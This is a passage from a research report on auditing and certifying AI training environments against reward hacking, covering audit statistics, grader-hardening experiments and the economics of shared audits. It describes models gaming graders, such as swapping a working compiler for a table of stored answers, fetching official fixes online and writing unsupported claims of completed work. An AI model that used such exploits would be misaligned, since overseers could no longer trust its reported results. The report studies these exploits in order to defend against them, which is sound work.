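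An auditor who finds no exploit in n attempts can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the exploit rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean attempts, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A million rollouts at that rate would still hit the exploit about 300 times.

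An auditor who only watches a model's attempts, without inspecting the grader, needs three million attempts with no exploit to rule out one that training would meet once on average. That is three times as many attempts as in the training run itself. At $7.50 per attempt, a figure based on Erdil and colleagues' estimate of computing costs, the audit would cost $22.5 million, more than the lab spends on training.

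The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the model in the audit behaves like the one in training. In practice, some tasks are weaker than others. In Zeng and colleagues' test, 23.2% of Gemini's attempts succeeded. If every task had been equally weak, three attempts at each would have cracked 55% of the tasks, but Gemini cracked only 37.3% because its successes clustered on the weakest ones.

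An auditor should spread attempts across many tasks. Suppose one task in a hundred has a flaw, and each attempt at a flawed task has a one in ten chance of finding it. A thousand attempts at one randomly chosen task have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, while one attempt at each of a thousand tasks has a 63% chance.

An audit model told to cheat succeeds more often than a model in training that is trying to do the work, so an auditor learns more from 10,000 deliberate attacks than from 10,000 ordinary rollouts. But the auditor is also at a disadvantage, because the model in training changes as it goes.

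### How training multiplies a rare success

A common training algorithm compares rollouts on the same task by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If half of 64 rollouts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1, but if only one succeeds, it gets a weight of 7.9. The algorithm therefore gives the most weight to rare successes, whether they are clever solutions or exploits.

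Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exploit turns up once in 100,000 attempts. It first appears after an average of 390 steps in a run with 256 rollouts per step, and after about 98 steps in a run with 1,024. If its share of rollouts then doubles every ten steps, it grows from 1 in 100,000 to half of all rollouts in 156 steps. If it had started ten times as common, that growth would have taken 123 steps. The initial rate, which an audit tries to measure, may therefore matter less than how fast the exploit spreads.

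Experiments support this. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts. They trained two small open models on programming exercises with known loopholes. One loophole let the model write the test function that checked its work. The other gave full reward to code that passed only the examples printed in the instruction. For each run, the researchers noted the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat.

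A model that cheated more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. With the same starting model, onset changed with the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and it also varied between runs of the same recipe. More rollouts per task could make onset earlier. Putting easy tasks first could too, and the researchers suggest this is because the hard tasks then bunch together late in training, when few honest solutions are left to compete with the cheats.

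SimHack is a simulator that tracks, for each task, the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else. It learns from real runs how a reward on one task shifts these probabilities on all the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers predicted the typical onset for eight recipes on the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions from five real runs of each recipe had an average error of 23.5%. One recipe had zero error in both averages, probably because none of its runs reached onset before training ended. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

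The researchers then picked four task orders that the simulator predicted would be safer. In real training, onset came on average 96.6% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The tasks and graders were the same throughout, so inspecting the environment alone could not have predicted the difference.

Counting how often each exploit occurs can also mislead an auditor about which to fix first. In the environment with printed examples, code that passed only those examples was usually an incorrect attempt at a real solution. Code that stored the expected answers was much rarer at first but became dominant during training.

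A lab could run such a simulation itself before training. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of computing on one graphics chip, less than three runs of the larger model. But a certifier would first need the lab's training recipe, which labs guard. Both loopholes were also known in advance, and the researchers could measure how often models used them with at most 1,024 attempts per task. The simulator can't predict the spread of an exploit that didn't appear in any of its reference runs, which is where an auditor would most like help.

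### Longer training and longer search

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training finds exploits that an unchanging model would miss in the same number of attempts. They built 32 simulations from real regulations, such as airline ticket conditions, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to score well under the old rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Each time it exploited one, they added a rule against it.

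During training, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. With the same number of attempts, the unchanged model found 53.75% in one large batch of samples. It found 42.81% when prompted repeatedly with the growing list of new rules, so the rules alone don't explain the advantage of training.

The advantage is modest and did not hold everywhere. On 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, each with planted loopholes, sampling found 60.6% of the loopholes and training only 52.1%. Liu and colleagues point out that planted loopholes run out early, whereas new ones can still be found in real rules. If that is right, a certifier who tests an audit method only on planted flaws will overrate it. The results also depend on language models, which simulated each strategy's consequences and judged whether it matched a known loophole.

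In five of the simulations, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores levelled off early in most of them, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but did not greatly reduce the number found. An audit that matches the first 10 rounds of training may therefore be a poor guide to the loopholes a model will have found by the 100th.

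Exploits can also emerge from a long search without any change to the model. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, including a database and an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work. More search did not reliably close this gap, and in the worst tenth of runs the gap often widened.

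In one run, an agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search continued and replaced it with a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An auditor who had stopped the search before the replacement would have seen a real compiler.

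Such deliberate cheating was rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked individually but failed when combined. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' results, but the two studies gave their models different instructions. Stronger models do the job more often when asked to do it, and in Zeng's test the stronger attackers also cheated more successfully when asked to cheat. The auditor should therefore state in the certificate whether the models were asked to do the job or to cheat.

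### Letting the auditor read the grader

The best argument against limiting a certificate this way is that an auditor with white-box access can read the grader's code and see what it checks and what it ignores, instead of searching blindly. If reading the code raises the chance of finding an exploit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt, 300 attempts with the code are about as likely to find one as 300,000 without it. A weaker model with the code might therefore find an exploit today that a stronger model without it would find only next year.

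Zeng and colleagues tested this idea with the hardening process described earlier. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest model in the test, attacked and repaired the 102 command-line tasks while able to read the grader's code. Three stronger models then attacked the hardened tasks under three levels of access. The table gives their attack success rates before and after hardening.

| Attacker | Instruction only | With a list of known exploits | With the grader's code |
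|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

White-box access accounted for much of the difference. When Luna worked without the grader's code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 91.2% of attacks when it could read the code, compared with 63.1% after the full process. Model fees were about $1.45 per task.

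The defence works only partly. Even without the code, Opus 5 hacked 17.6% of the hardened tasks within three attempts. It hacked 50.3% of the hardened tasks in SETA, a collection of 155 automatically generated tasks that probably resembles bulk-produced training material more closely. Hardening also has diminishing returns. Moving the grader out of the attacker's reach and two rounds of repair cut Opus 5's white-box hack rate from 99.3% to 76.8%, but the next thirteen rounds cut it only to 63.1%.

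Across all three collections, Opus 5 hacked 295 tasks without seeing the code. After hardening, 201 of those tasks withstood three attempts each. This is encouraging for the tasks as a group, but it is weak evidence that any one task is secure, because three failed attempts only show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 63% of the time.

Blind testing alone can be badly misleading. On a set of 53 tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips, GPT-5.6-Sol failed in all 159 of its blind attacks after the researchers moved the grader to a separate system. A certificate based on those attacks would have given the set a perfect score. When the same model had the grader's code, 96.9% of its attacks succeeded.

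A buyer needs both rates. A model in training normally can't read the grader, so the white-box rate probably overstates the danger at the start. But the model receives a reward after every rollout and gradually learns what the grader accepts, so the blind rate probably understates the danger later. Hardening by Luna also doesn't guarantee safety against models that did not exist at the time. Opus 5 already has a successor, Opus 5.5, which Rajan used as a reviewer.

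### Minutes for safes, points for smartcards

Other industries that certify products against attack state the attack in the rating. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), known as UL 687, sorts safes by the tools they resist and the surfaces attacked. A TL-15 safe resists tools on its door and front face for 15 minutes, while a TL-30X6 safe resists them on its door and whole body for 30 minutes. The most demanding class that UL (2009) lists, TXTL-60X6, adds torches and explosives to the tools a safe must resist.

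The standard also fixes the attacker's resources. According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, by the manufacturer American Security Safes, two testers attack a TL-30 safe, and they may use power saws and cutting wheels that the TL-15 test excludes. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that the clock runs only while a tool touches the safe, so a 30-minute test can take much longer. An equivalent test of an environment would count attempts or tokens instead of days.

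Safe ratings are conservative in a way that environment ratings would not be. According to the European standard, BSI's *Secure storage units*, a real burglary may well take considerably longer than the test. Burglars usually have worse tools and conditions than the testers. A lab's training run, however, makes far more attempts to exploit an environment than an auditor can.

Computer security has a more flexible scale. Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories evaluate products such as smartcards and operating systems, rates an attack by what the attacker needs. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. Each factor adds points, and the more points the easiest successful attack scores, the stronger the product. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives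 the points for four of the factors. An attack scores 19 if it takes more than six months, 8 if it needs a team of experts in several fields, 11 if it needs critical inside knowledge, and 10 if access to the product is difficult, for a total of 48 before equipment. An attack that a layman completes within a week, using public information and unlimited access, scores 1.

The factors carry over to environments fairly well.

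| Common Criteria factor | Equivalent for a training environment |
|---|---|
| Time | Attempts per task and tokens per attempt |
| Expertise | The attacking model and its instructions |
| Knowledge of the product | Whether the attacker sees the grader's code or known exploits |
| Opportunity | Whether the attacker learns its reward and can try again |
| Equipment | Tools, internet access and computing power |

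The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, then adds the two scores. In GlobalPlatform's summary, time is worth up to 6 points for finding the attack and up to 10 for repeating it. An attack that took months to find may take minutes to repeat once someone publishes a script. Repeating an exploit in training takes almost no effort, so an environment's score should rest almost entirely on the effort needed to find the exploit the first time.

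Common Criteria also sets a standard for what the evaluator must know. For the two lower levels of vulnerability analysis, its *CEM:2022* (2022) calls for familiarity with security bulletins and mailing lists. For the upper three, the evaluator must also search conference papers and university research. A certifier of environments could similarly require the auditor to try every published exploit before inventing new ones. But trying these can't be the whole audit. In Zeng and colleagues' results, attackers given a list of known exploits did worse after hardening than attackers without one, presumably because the list led them to look for flaws that were no longer there.

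### What the certificate would have to state

The following entries describe an invented environment.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Expense-claims environment 2.3, with a digital fingerprint of every file, including the graders |
| Coverage | All 500 tasks |
| Attacker | Claude Opus 5 with a command line, told to earn the reward without doing the task |
| Access | First the instruction only, then the grader's code as well |
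| Attempts | 20 blind and 5 white-box attempts per task, fixed in advance |
| Blind result | No exploits in 10,000 attempts |
| White-box result | Exploits on 40 tasks (8%), each identified |
| Rule for counting | A passing answer is an exploit if it violates the written instruction; two reviewers decide |
| Correct answers | Graders rejected valid work on 6 tasks |
| Date and expiry | 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027 |

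The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. It ties the result to one version, so a vendor can't ship a less careful version under the same certificate. The number of attempts has to be fixed in advance because an auditor who can stop at will may stop before an attack succeeds. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) is a precedent from security testing that defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task beforehand.

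The table omits the training recipe because it belongs to the buyer, but the buyer can still use the certificate to estimate how often a flaw might be rewarded. Ten thousand clean blind attempts put the rate of a flaw shared by all the tasks below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Over 50,000 planned rollouts, such a flaw could still be rewarded up to 15 times before training makes it more common. For a flaw confined to one task, 20 clean attempts only lower the limit to 14%. The white-box result helps most here because it comes from a far more capable search of each task.

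Such an audit costs about $94,000 (12,500 attempts at $7.50 each), or $188 per task, which is nearly as much as the cheapest tasks sell for. Shorter tasks would cost much less to attack.

### When it should expire

A certificate goes out of date when the product changes or when attackers improve. The fingerprint ties the certificate to one version of the product, but attackers improve even when the files stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model's chance of finding a given flaw doubles every three months. A limit of 3 in 10,000 would become 12 in 10,000 after six months and 48 in 10,000 after a year. The certifier could measure how fast attackers actually improve by keeping a fixed set of old environments and attacking it with each new model.

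Vendors also update their environments and add tasks, so a certifier may want to vouch for a product line or a vendor's methods instead of one set of files. The certifier then needs to know whether the vendor will keep up its standards after passing. *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) analyses this problem with a model in which buyers can't see a firm's quality.

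In the model, quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random at an average rate λ, and quality after each shock depends on how much the firm is investing then. The firm can pay a certifier to reveal its current quality. Buyers pay according to their belief that quality is high. If they think the firm has stopped investing, that belief falls steadily until the next certificate.

A vendor has the least incentive to invest in quality just after certification, because high quality then matters only if it lasts until the next test, and a shock may change it before that. If the discount rate is r, shocks arrive at rate λ, and the next test is T years away, the value of having high quality is e^(−(r+λ)T) times its value on the day of the test. With one shock a year on average and r at 10%, a vendor with a new three-month certificate has 76% of the test-day incentive. This falls to 33% with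 a new one-year certificate and 4% with a new three-year certificate.

Very short certificates have the opposite fault, because fees use up the reward for quality. Marinovic and colleagues describe an over-certification trap, in which buyers expect frequent renewal and take any delay as a sign that quality has dropped. A good firm then has to keep paying to renew even when it would rather wait, and it can end up earning less than it would without certification. Lower fees don't solve this, because buyers then expect renewal even more often.

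Vendors of environments could easily end up paying for a new audit at every model release if labs began to distrust any environment that had not been tested against the newest model. Each new model gives labs a reason to doubt old results, and automated attacks are cheap enough to repeat.

The model's remedy is an industry standard that fixes when certificates expire and does not let firms renew early. Buyers then have no reason to infer anything about a firm from the fact that its certificate is a few months old. American health plans renew their accreditation every three years, at a total cost of $30,000 to $100,000. People can disagree about the right interval even when the product changes slowly. American medical specialty boards had asked doctors to recertify every ten years, and when the boards changed this to every two to five years in 2014, more than 20,000 doctors signed a petition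 to reverse the change.

The interval for environments would have to be months because attackers improve quickly. A fixed date would also need an exception for emergencies. If someone publishes an exploit in grading software that many environments share, the certifier should suspend all the affected certificates at once.

When certification is cheap, the best policy in the model after a failed test is to let the firm try again after a set time. When certification is expensive and quality is easy to improve, excluding the firm after one failure can work better. Cheap automated audits therefore favour leniency. But the model assumes that the test never makes mistakes, and an audit of environments can miss flaws. If an audit catches a certain flaw 80% of the time, a vendor who submits the same faulty environment five times has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A lenient certifier would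 therefore have to require a repair before each retest and record the earlier failures on the certificate.

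## What one shared audit saves, and what each lab would still check

When several labs buy the same environment, each has to look for the same faults. A certifier could do most of that work once and share the result with all of them. The work saved depends on how many labs buy the environment and how much checking each would still do itself.

### The saving as a formula

Suppose n labs buy the same tasks, and a full private check costs each of them m. Without a certifier they spend nm in total. A shared audit costs a, and afterwards each lab spends r on the checks it still wants to run. The saving is

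nm − (a + nr)

or, rearranged, n(m − r) − a. Each lab saves m − r, and these savings together have to cover the cost of the audit.

In an invented example with 1,000 tasks, a full private check (m) costs $100,000, a shared audit (a) costs the same, and the checks each lab would still run after the audit (r) cost $30,000. Five labs working separately would spend $500,000 in total, compared with $250,000 if they shared an audit. A single buyer would spend $130,000 with the audit, compared with $100,000 for a private check. The break-even point is a/(m − r), or 1.43 buyers, so sharing saves money with two or more buyers.

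| Buyers | Leftover check $30,000 | Leftover check $60,000 | Leftover check $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$30,000 | −$60,000 | −$90,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | −$20,000 | −$80,000 |
| 3 | $110,000 | $20,000 | −$70,000 |
| 5 | $250,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

The last column describes labs that distrust outside checks and repeat nearly all of them. Ten such labs would have to buy the environment for the shared audit to break even. If r equals m, the shared audit adds expense no matter how many labs buy the environment.

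Exclusive contracts are common, and labs pay several times the ordinary price for them. They reduce n to one, so there is no gain from sharing an audit. An outside audit of an exclusive environment saves money only if it costs less than the work it replaces, which costs $70,000 in the example. Even without exclusive contracts, a typical small vendor has no more than three customers.

Exclusive tasks may still run on shared software. Epoch AI notes that a single imitation of a program such as Excel can support hundreds of tasks. A vendor could sell different tasks on the same imitation to several labs, and a certifier could audit the shared parts once. In the formula, n would then be the number of labs using the software, even if each task had only one buyer.

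The formula also leaves out the damage an audit prevents. Erdil and colleagues estimate that computing costs $480 per task, so the single buyer's extra $30,000 would pay for one training run on about 63 tasks. If the outside audit caught more than 63 faulty tasks that the lab's own check would have missed, it would be worth buying even for one lab.

### What labs already check

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi checked tasks that it had built, taken from public collections or licensed from vendors. For coding tasks with a reference solution, it ran the tests before and after applying the solution and required the same outcome in eight reruns. An agent then attempted each coding task four times. A second agent read all four attempts, worked out what a correct answer needed, and compared its verdicts with the rewards.

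Next, Xiaomi had a model search the prepared environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. This "hack agent" started from tricks seen in early experiments and found many others that the company had not observed in training. Xiaomi blocked them and kept rerunning the agent, blocking what it found each time, until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

Some cheating still occurred during training, but confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout for both models that Xiaomi trained. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would be 500 per step. On most coding tasks, a grading model set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero so that the algorithm would not reinforce it. Cheating that the checks missed kept its reward and isn't counted in these figures, so the true rate may be higher.

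A certificate issued before training could not replace this last check. Grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model, or about $330,000. The grading models also scored honest work, so only part of that sum paid for detecting cheating.

The company General Reasoning had more trouble. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model on 147 environments, which it had audited beforehand. During training, it examined 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts every one to three days, and by the end it had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. One of the paper's lessons is that "the policy", meaning the model in training, "is the most thorough auditor".

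They searched the rollouts for crashes, results that should have been impossible, and suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also looked for many rollouts with exactly the same score, which usually means that a fixed answer earns it. In one environment, the task was to write a program that runs WebAssembly, a format for compiled web software. A program that printed "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 rollouts got exactly that score.

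When one way of getting the answer was closed, the model often found another. OpenSWE, an open set of coding tasks, had left the official fix in the code's history. After General Reasoning removed it, the model fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 rollouts. Those rollouts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

### Which checks a certificate could replace

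General Reasoning's record gives a rough idea of how much work a lab could leave to a certifier. The counts below come from Zarov and colleagues, and an environment can appear in more than one row. The last column is an inference from their descriptions of the faults.

| Fault fixed during training | Environments | Would one audit serve every buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback revealed answers or hidden tests | 60 | Yes |
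| Crashes, memory limits, stalled servers | 49 | Partly; it depends on the buyer's computers |
| Broken tasks or wrong grading | 34 | Yes |
| Several agents interfered with each other | 24 | Only if buyers train agents in groups |
| A constant answer earned much of the reward | 16 | Yes |
| Solutions left in files, code history or online | 14 | Partly; it depends on the buyer's network rules |

The most common fault is also one of the easiest to check once on behalf of all labs. If an environment returns the names of hidden tests after a failed attempt, it does so for every lab, and an auditor who reads the feedback will see it. Other faults depend on how a lab trains. General Reasoning trains up to nine agents together on a task, so it ran into clashes over shared files that a lab training single agents would never encounter.

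Faults that appear only on the buyer's own system are the main reason r can't fall to zero. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public set of command-line tasks. In their setup, 22 solutions failed their tasks' tests, 10 produced no verdict and one environment did not build, so only half the tasks were usable. The cause may be their setup rather than the tasks, but a lab with the same problem would still be training on wrong rewards.

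This part of the remaining check need not be expensive. A lab can run every reference solution and an empty answer on its own machines before training, then read a sample of early rollouts. Auriel W's rule of thumb is to repair the environment before blaming the model if the environment itself causes more than 5% of attempts to fail.

Common technical standards would lower the cost further. After its month-long freeze, Anthropic required all its rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, according to a statement quoted in the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. If several labs accepted the same specification, a certifier could test each environment against it once, and each lab would have fewer unexpected problems when installing it.

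### Vendors and open tools

Vendors also test their own products. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores* (Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues) describes the checks that the vendor Centific runs before delivery. Four scripted agents attempt every task. One follows the correct solution, one cheats, one does nothing and one acts at random.

In one task, the agents had to compare pricing sheets with contracts and report any problems. The correct agent used its tools 75 times. The cheating agent never used them and wrote a paragraph claiming it had done and verified everything. The grader gave the cheating agent full marks on four rubric items and gave the correct agent zero on three of them. The cheating agent outscored the correct one on 13 of 16 tasks. Centific says it now grades the state of the simulated systems after the run, so an unsupported claim gets no marks.

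This is a seller's account, and it ends with an invitation to contact the company. Centific doesn't say how it chose the 16 tasks or how many faults remain after its checks. Its advice to buyers is still useful. They should ask for the cheating agent's score on every task, the score for doing nothing, and a fresh run of the reference solution after the vendor's last change. If the vendor also provides the scripted agents, a lab can rerun a sample to check the results.

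The free tool *rlenv_audit* does a lighter version of this for environments on a public hub run by the company Prime Intellect. An AI agent writes about 20 trial answers, compares the grader's scores with its own judgement, and reads a small batch of rollouts. Three of the six checks are optional, because they need a model to run or a dataset for comparison, and a skipped check doesn't count towards the score. The environment in the sample report gets 8.5 out of 10, but would get 9.1 if the user skipped all three. A buyer comparing two scores would have to find out which checks each user had run.

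### No independent certifier yet

No organisation appears to offer independent certification of training environments as of December 2026. One could be doing so privately, since contracts between labs and vendors are rarely public.

The closest public proposal is Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also intends to examine how labs train them. It suggests that outside assessors could inspect environments, graders, rollouts and unfinished versions of the model. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an assessment would cover one lab's training run, whereas a certifier would judge a product for all its buyers.

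Apollo Research doubts that labs would gain much from outside help with ordinary reward hacking. Labs already lose money when cheating holds back a model's abilities, so they have good reason to look for it, and they know their own systems far better than an outsider could. Outsiders have the advantage on problems that labs have less incentive to study. They can also spread the cost of their research over several developers, but only if outside assessments become normal practice.

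In a forum reply, Jongwon Park disagrees with the first point, arguing that members of an internal team share the same blind spots and can't remove them by searching harder. Companies with strong security teams still hire outsiders to attack their systems and pay strangers who report bugs.

Park gives no data, but General Reasoning's audit found that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks in an open set from Xiaomi's MiMo project, about a fifth, still had the solution on another branch of the code. Xiaomi's report describes removing later code history from every task. It is unclear whether Xiaomi screened these tasks with its hack agent. If it did, a second lab found a common fault that the first had tried to remove.

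### Shared repair of public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are the closest existing example of shared verification, because many labs use the same tasks and can all adopt the same fixes. The 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human and model review and exploit testing before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, combined these reports with records of past attempts and an automated audit. They repaired 28 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Chinese lab Z.ai had already flagged 11 of these tasks in its own audit, and public reports had flagged 5, with some overlap. The other 14 were newly identified. The repairs changed individual systems' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Any lab can now use the corrected tasks without repeating the work.

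The automated audit was only good enough for a first pass. Its 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall mean that it flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired. These figures overstate its accuracy, because the audit had helped to choose the repairs. In a test on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, people confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found faults that it had missed, including a wrong reference answer. The cost of a shared audit therefore has to include paying people who can judge the flags.

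Terminal-Bench also shows that an environment can break while its files stay the same. In 12 of the 28 tasks, a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since release. A digital fingerprint of the environment would not reveal this. But all of these faults made the reference solution fail, so a certifier could catch them by running the solutions on a schedule. Each run would serve every buyer.

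Even after a shared repair, each lab would still need to check how much time and memory a task needs on its own system. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one set of agent software than with another, and most of the gap closed when both had more time. A lab whose models work more slowly than the certifier's would have to set its own time limits.

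The repair of SWE-Bench Pro gives a better idea of what sharing saves. Engineers spent 404 hours judging flagged tasks for Dan and colleagues, which comes to about $30,000 at the $75 an hour assumed earlier. If five labs had each paid for the same judgements, together they would have spent about $150,000.

Paying engineers to judge the flags was worthwhile, since they rejected the flags on 45 tasks. The last round of automated audits, which had raised the flags, was also worthwhile, because it led to the removal of 89 tasks even though about 700 of the 731 tasks had already passed an earlier round of audit and repair.

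Several teams partly duplicated each other's work even though everything was public. After OpenAI's audit in July 2026, a second group released a version with 102 refined tasks, based partly on OpenAI's findings, and Dan and colleagues released their own version in October. The groups also chose different remedies. Dan and colleagues never changed a hidden test to match an instruction and relied on blind attempts by engineers, while the second group checked its changes with models. A lab that prefers one set of rules might not accept an audit done under another, which would raise r.

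### Who pays for the shared audit

In the example with five buyers, the audit costs $100,000 and saves each lab $70,000 in private checking, so no lab would pay for it alone, although together they would save $350,000. If two labs split the bill, each spends $80,000 in total, which is $20,000 less than before, while the other three spend only $30,000 each. Every lab would therefore rather wait for others to pay, which economists call free-riding, and if all of them wait, nobody orders the audit.

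A certifier can limit free-riding by selling the report to each lab separately. Any fee below $70,000 leaves a buyer better off, and five fees of $20,000 cover the cost. But even a public list of the products that passed would let labs skip some of their own checks without paying.

Rivalry makes the problem worse, because a lab that pays for a public audit also helps its competitors train better models. If a lab finds a fault in a shared environment, it can fix its own copy and say nothing while the others keep training with the flaw.

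Benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties because labs benefit from making them public. Labs use the scores to advertise their models, and a faulty benchmark may understate what a model can do. Buchanan and colleagues' acknowledgements thank American research agencies along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Scale AI helped repair its own benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A lab has no comparable reason to pay to repair a training environment that its rivals also use, since the public doesn't see the environment or its results.

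### When every lab relies on the same audit

Sharing also changes which labs are affected when an audit misses something. Suppose a full check misses a certain exploit 10% of the time, the smaller check each lab still runs misses it half the time, and all checks fail independently. The results below are for five labs, with the costs used above.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Average number of labs affected | Chance that all five are affected |
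|---|---|---|---|
| Five full private checks | $500,000 | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| One shared audit and nothing else | $100,000 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Shared audit and five leftover checks | $250,000 | 0.25 | 0.3% |

With one shared audit and no further checks, an exploit reaches the same number of labs on average as with five private checks. But under the shared audit, it reaches either all five labs or none. If all five train on the same flaw, none has an unaffected model to compare with its own. Adding the checks each lab would still run halves the average harm, and the total still costs half as much as five full checks.

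The leftover checks help this much only if they differ from the shared audit and from each other. If all five labs used the same attacking model with the same instructions, their checks would tend to miss the same exploits. If the checks always failed together, the exploit would have a 5% chance of reaching all five labs instead of 0.3%. Each lab should spend its leftover budget on methods the certifier did not use, such as attacks by its own unreleased model.

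Open training sets already carry this kind of risk. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) presents 32,079 coding tasks from 3,617 software projects, produced automatically and not verified by hand. When General Reasoning used the collection, every failed attempt returned the name of each hidden test and whether that test had passed. Xiaomi also drew on a 2026 collection by the SWE-rebench team, probably the same one. The leak may have been in the software General Reasoning used to run the tasks, in which case it would not have affected Xiaomi. If it was in the collection itself, every lab that used the tasks had to find it separately.

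Sharing an audit can also speed up fixes. General Reasoning found that environments were grading repeated submissions, and fixed 48 of them by moving them to a corrected version of a shared software library. A certifier that knew which products used a faulty component could warn all their buyers on the same day, while a lab that had done its own private audit would get no such warning.

### What an outsider could know

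A lab should usually find more exploits in a direct search than an outside auditor would, because it has stronger models that it has not released. An auditor who can read the grader's code narrows the gap somewhat, but the lab may be able to read it too. The auditor would therefore need to bring information that no single lab has.

Some of that information would come from other labs' training runs. Once one lab's training finds a rare exploit, an auditor can try it on every environment that uses the same grading software, perhaps just once on each. Without the report, even a lab with a better model would have to search for the exploit from scratch.

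Reports can also help when the software differs, because the same kinds of mistake recur. For example, 60 of General Reasoning's 147 environments had revealed answers in their feedback, and an auditor who knew this would examine the feedback first. NIST, the American standards agency, has a public page about models that cheat on evaluations. A pool of reports on training environments would need more detail: the affected component and version, how the model cheats, and how to reproduce it.

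Someone would have to verify each report before others acted on it. Buchanan and colleagues found that some repairs proposed by Terminal-Bench users fixed only the symptom, for example by loosening a rule for matching text. A certifier could reproduce the exploit, check the proposed repair and tell the vendor, work that each lab would otherwise repeat.

The other advantage is a record of each vendor's work for all its customers. Labs spread their orders over many vendors, so each lab may know little about any one of them. A lab that inspects 20 randomly chosen tasks from a new vendor and finds no faults can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of the vendor's tasks are faulty. If five labs each inspect 20 different tasks this way, find no faults and pool their results, the limit falls to 3%. A pooled record would also show whether earlier repairs had lasted and whether the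 vendor had reused a faulty component in a new product.

These records would depend on contributions from labs, which would again be tempted to free-ride. A lab that reports an exploit helps its rivals immediately but benefits only if they report theirs. The certifier could share the records only with labs that contribute, provided that contributing didn't reveal how they train their models. A new certifier would have no records to offer its first customers, but it could start with public material, such as the Terminal-Bench defect reports and the faults that General Reasoning has described.

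## How much a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier that knows every fault in an environment still has to decide what to publish. It could honestly release all its test results or only the word "passed". Economists have worked out what a profit-seeking certifier would choose. Their models mostly assume that it never lies and measures quality perfectly, so the only open question is how much it discloses.

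### One certifier and a pass mark

The standard model comes from Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*.

1. The certifier commits to a fee and a disclosure rule, which is its announced policy on what to publish.
2. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and decides whether to pay for a test.
3. The certifier tests the products it receives and publishes what the rule requires.
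4. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, given its certificate or the lack of one.

Lizzeri finds that, in a range of settings, a certifier without competitors reveals only whether quality is above a minimum. The certifier can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose an environment's value to a lab is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Environments with negative values do more harm than good in training. An unsold environment is worth nothing to its vendor. Without a certifier, labs expect an average value of 0 and pay nothing.

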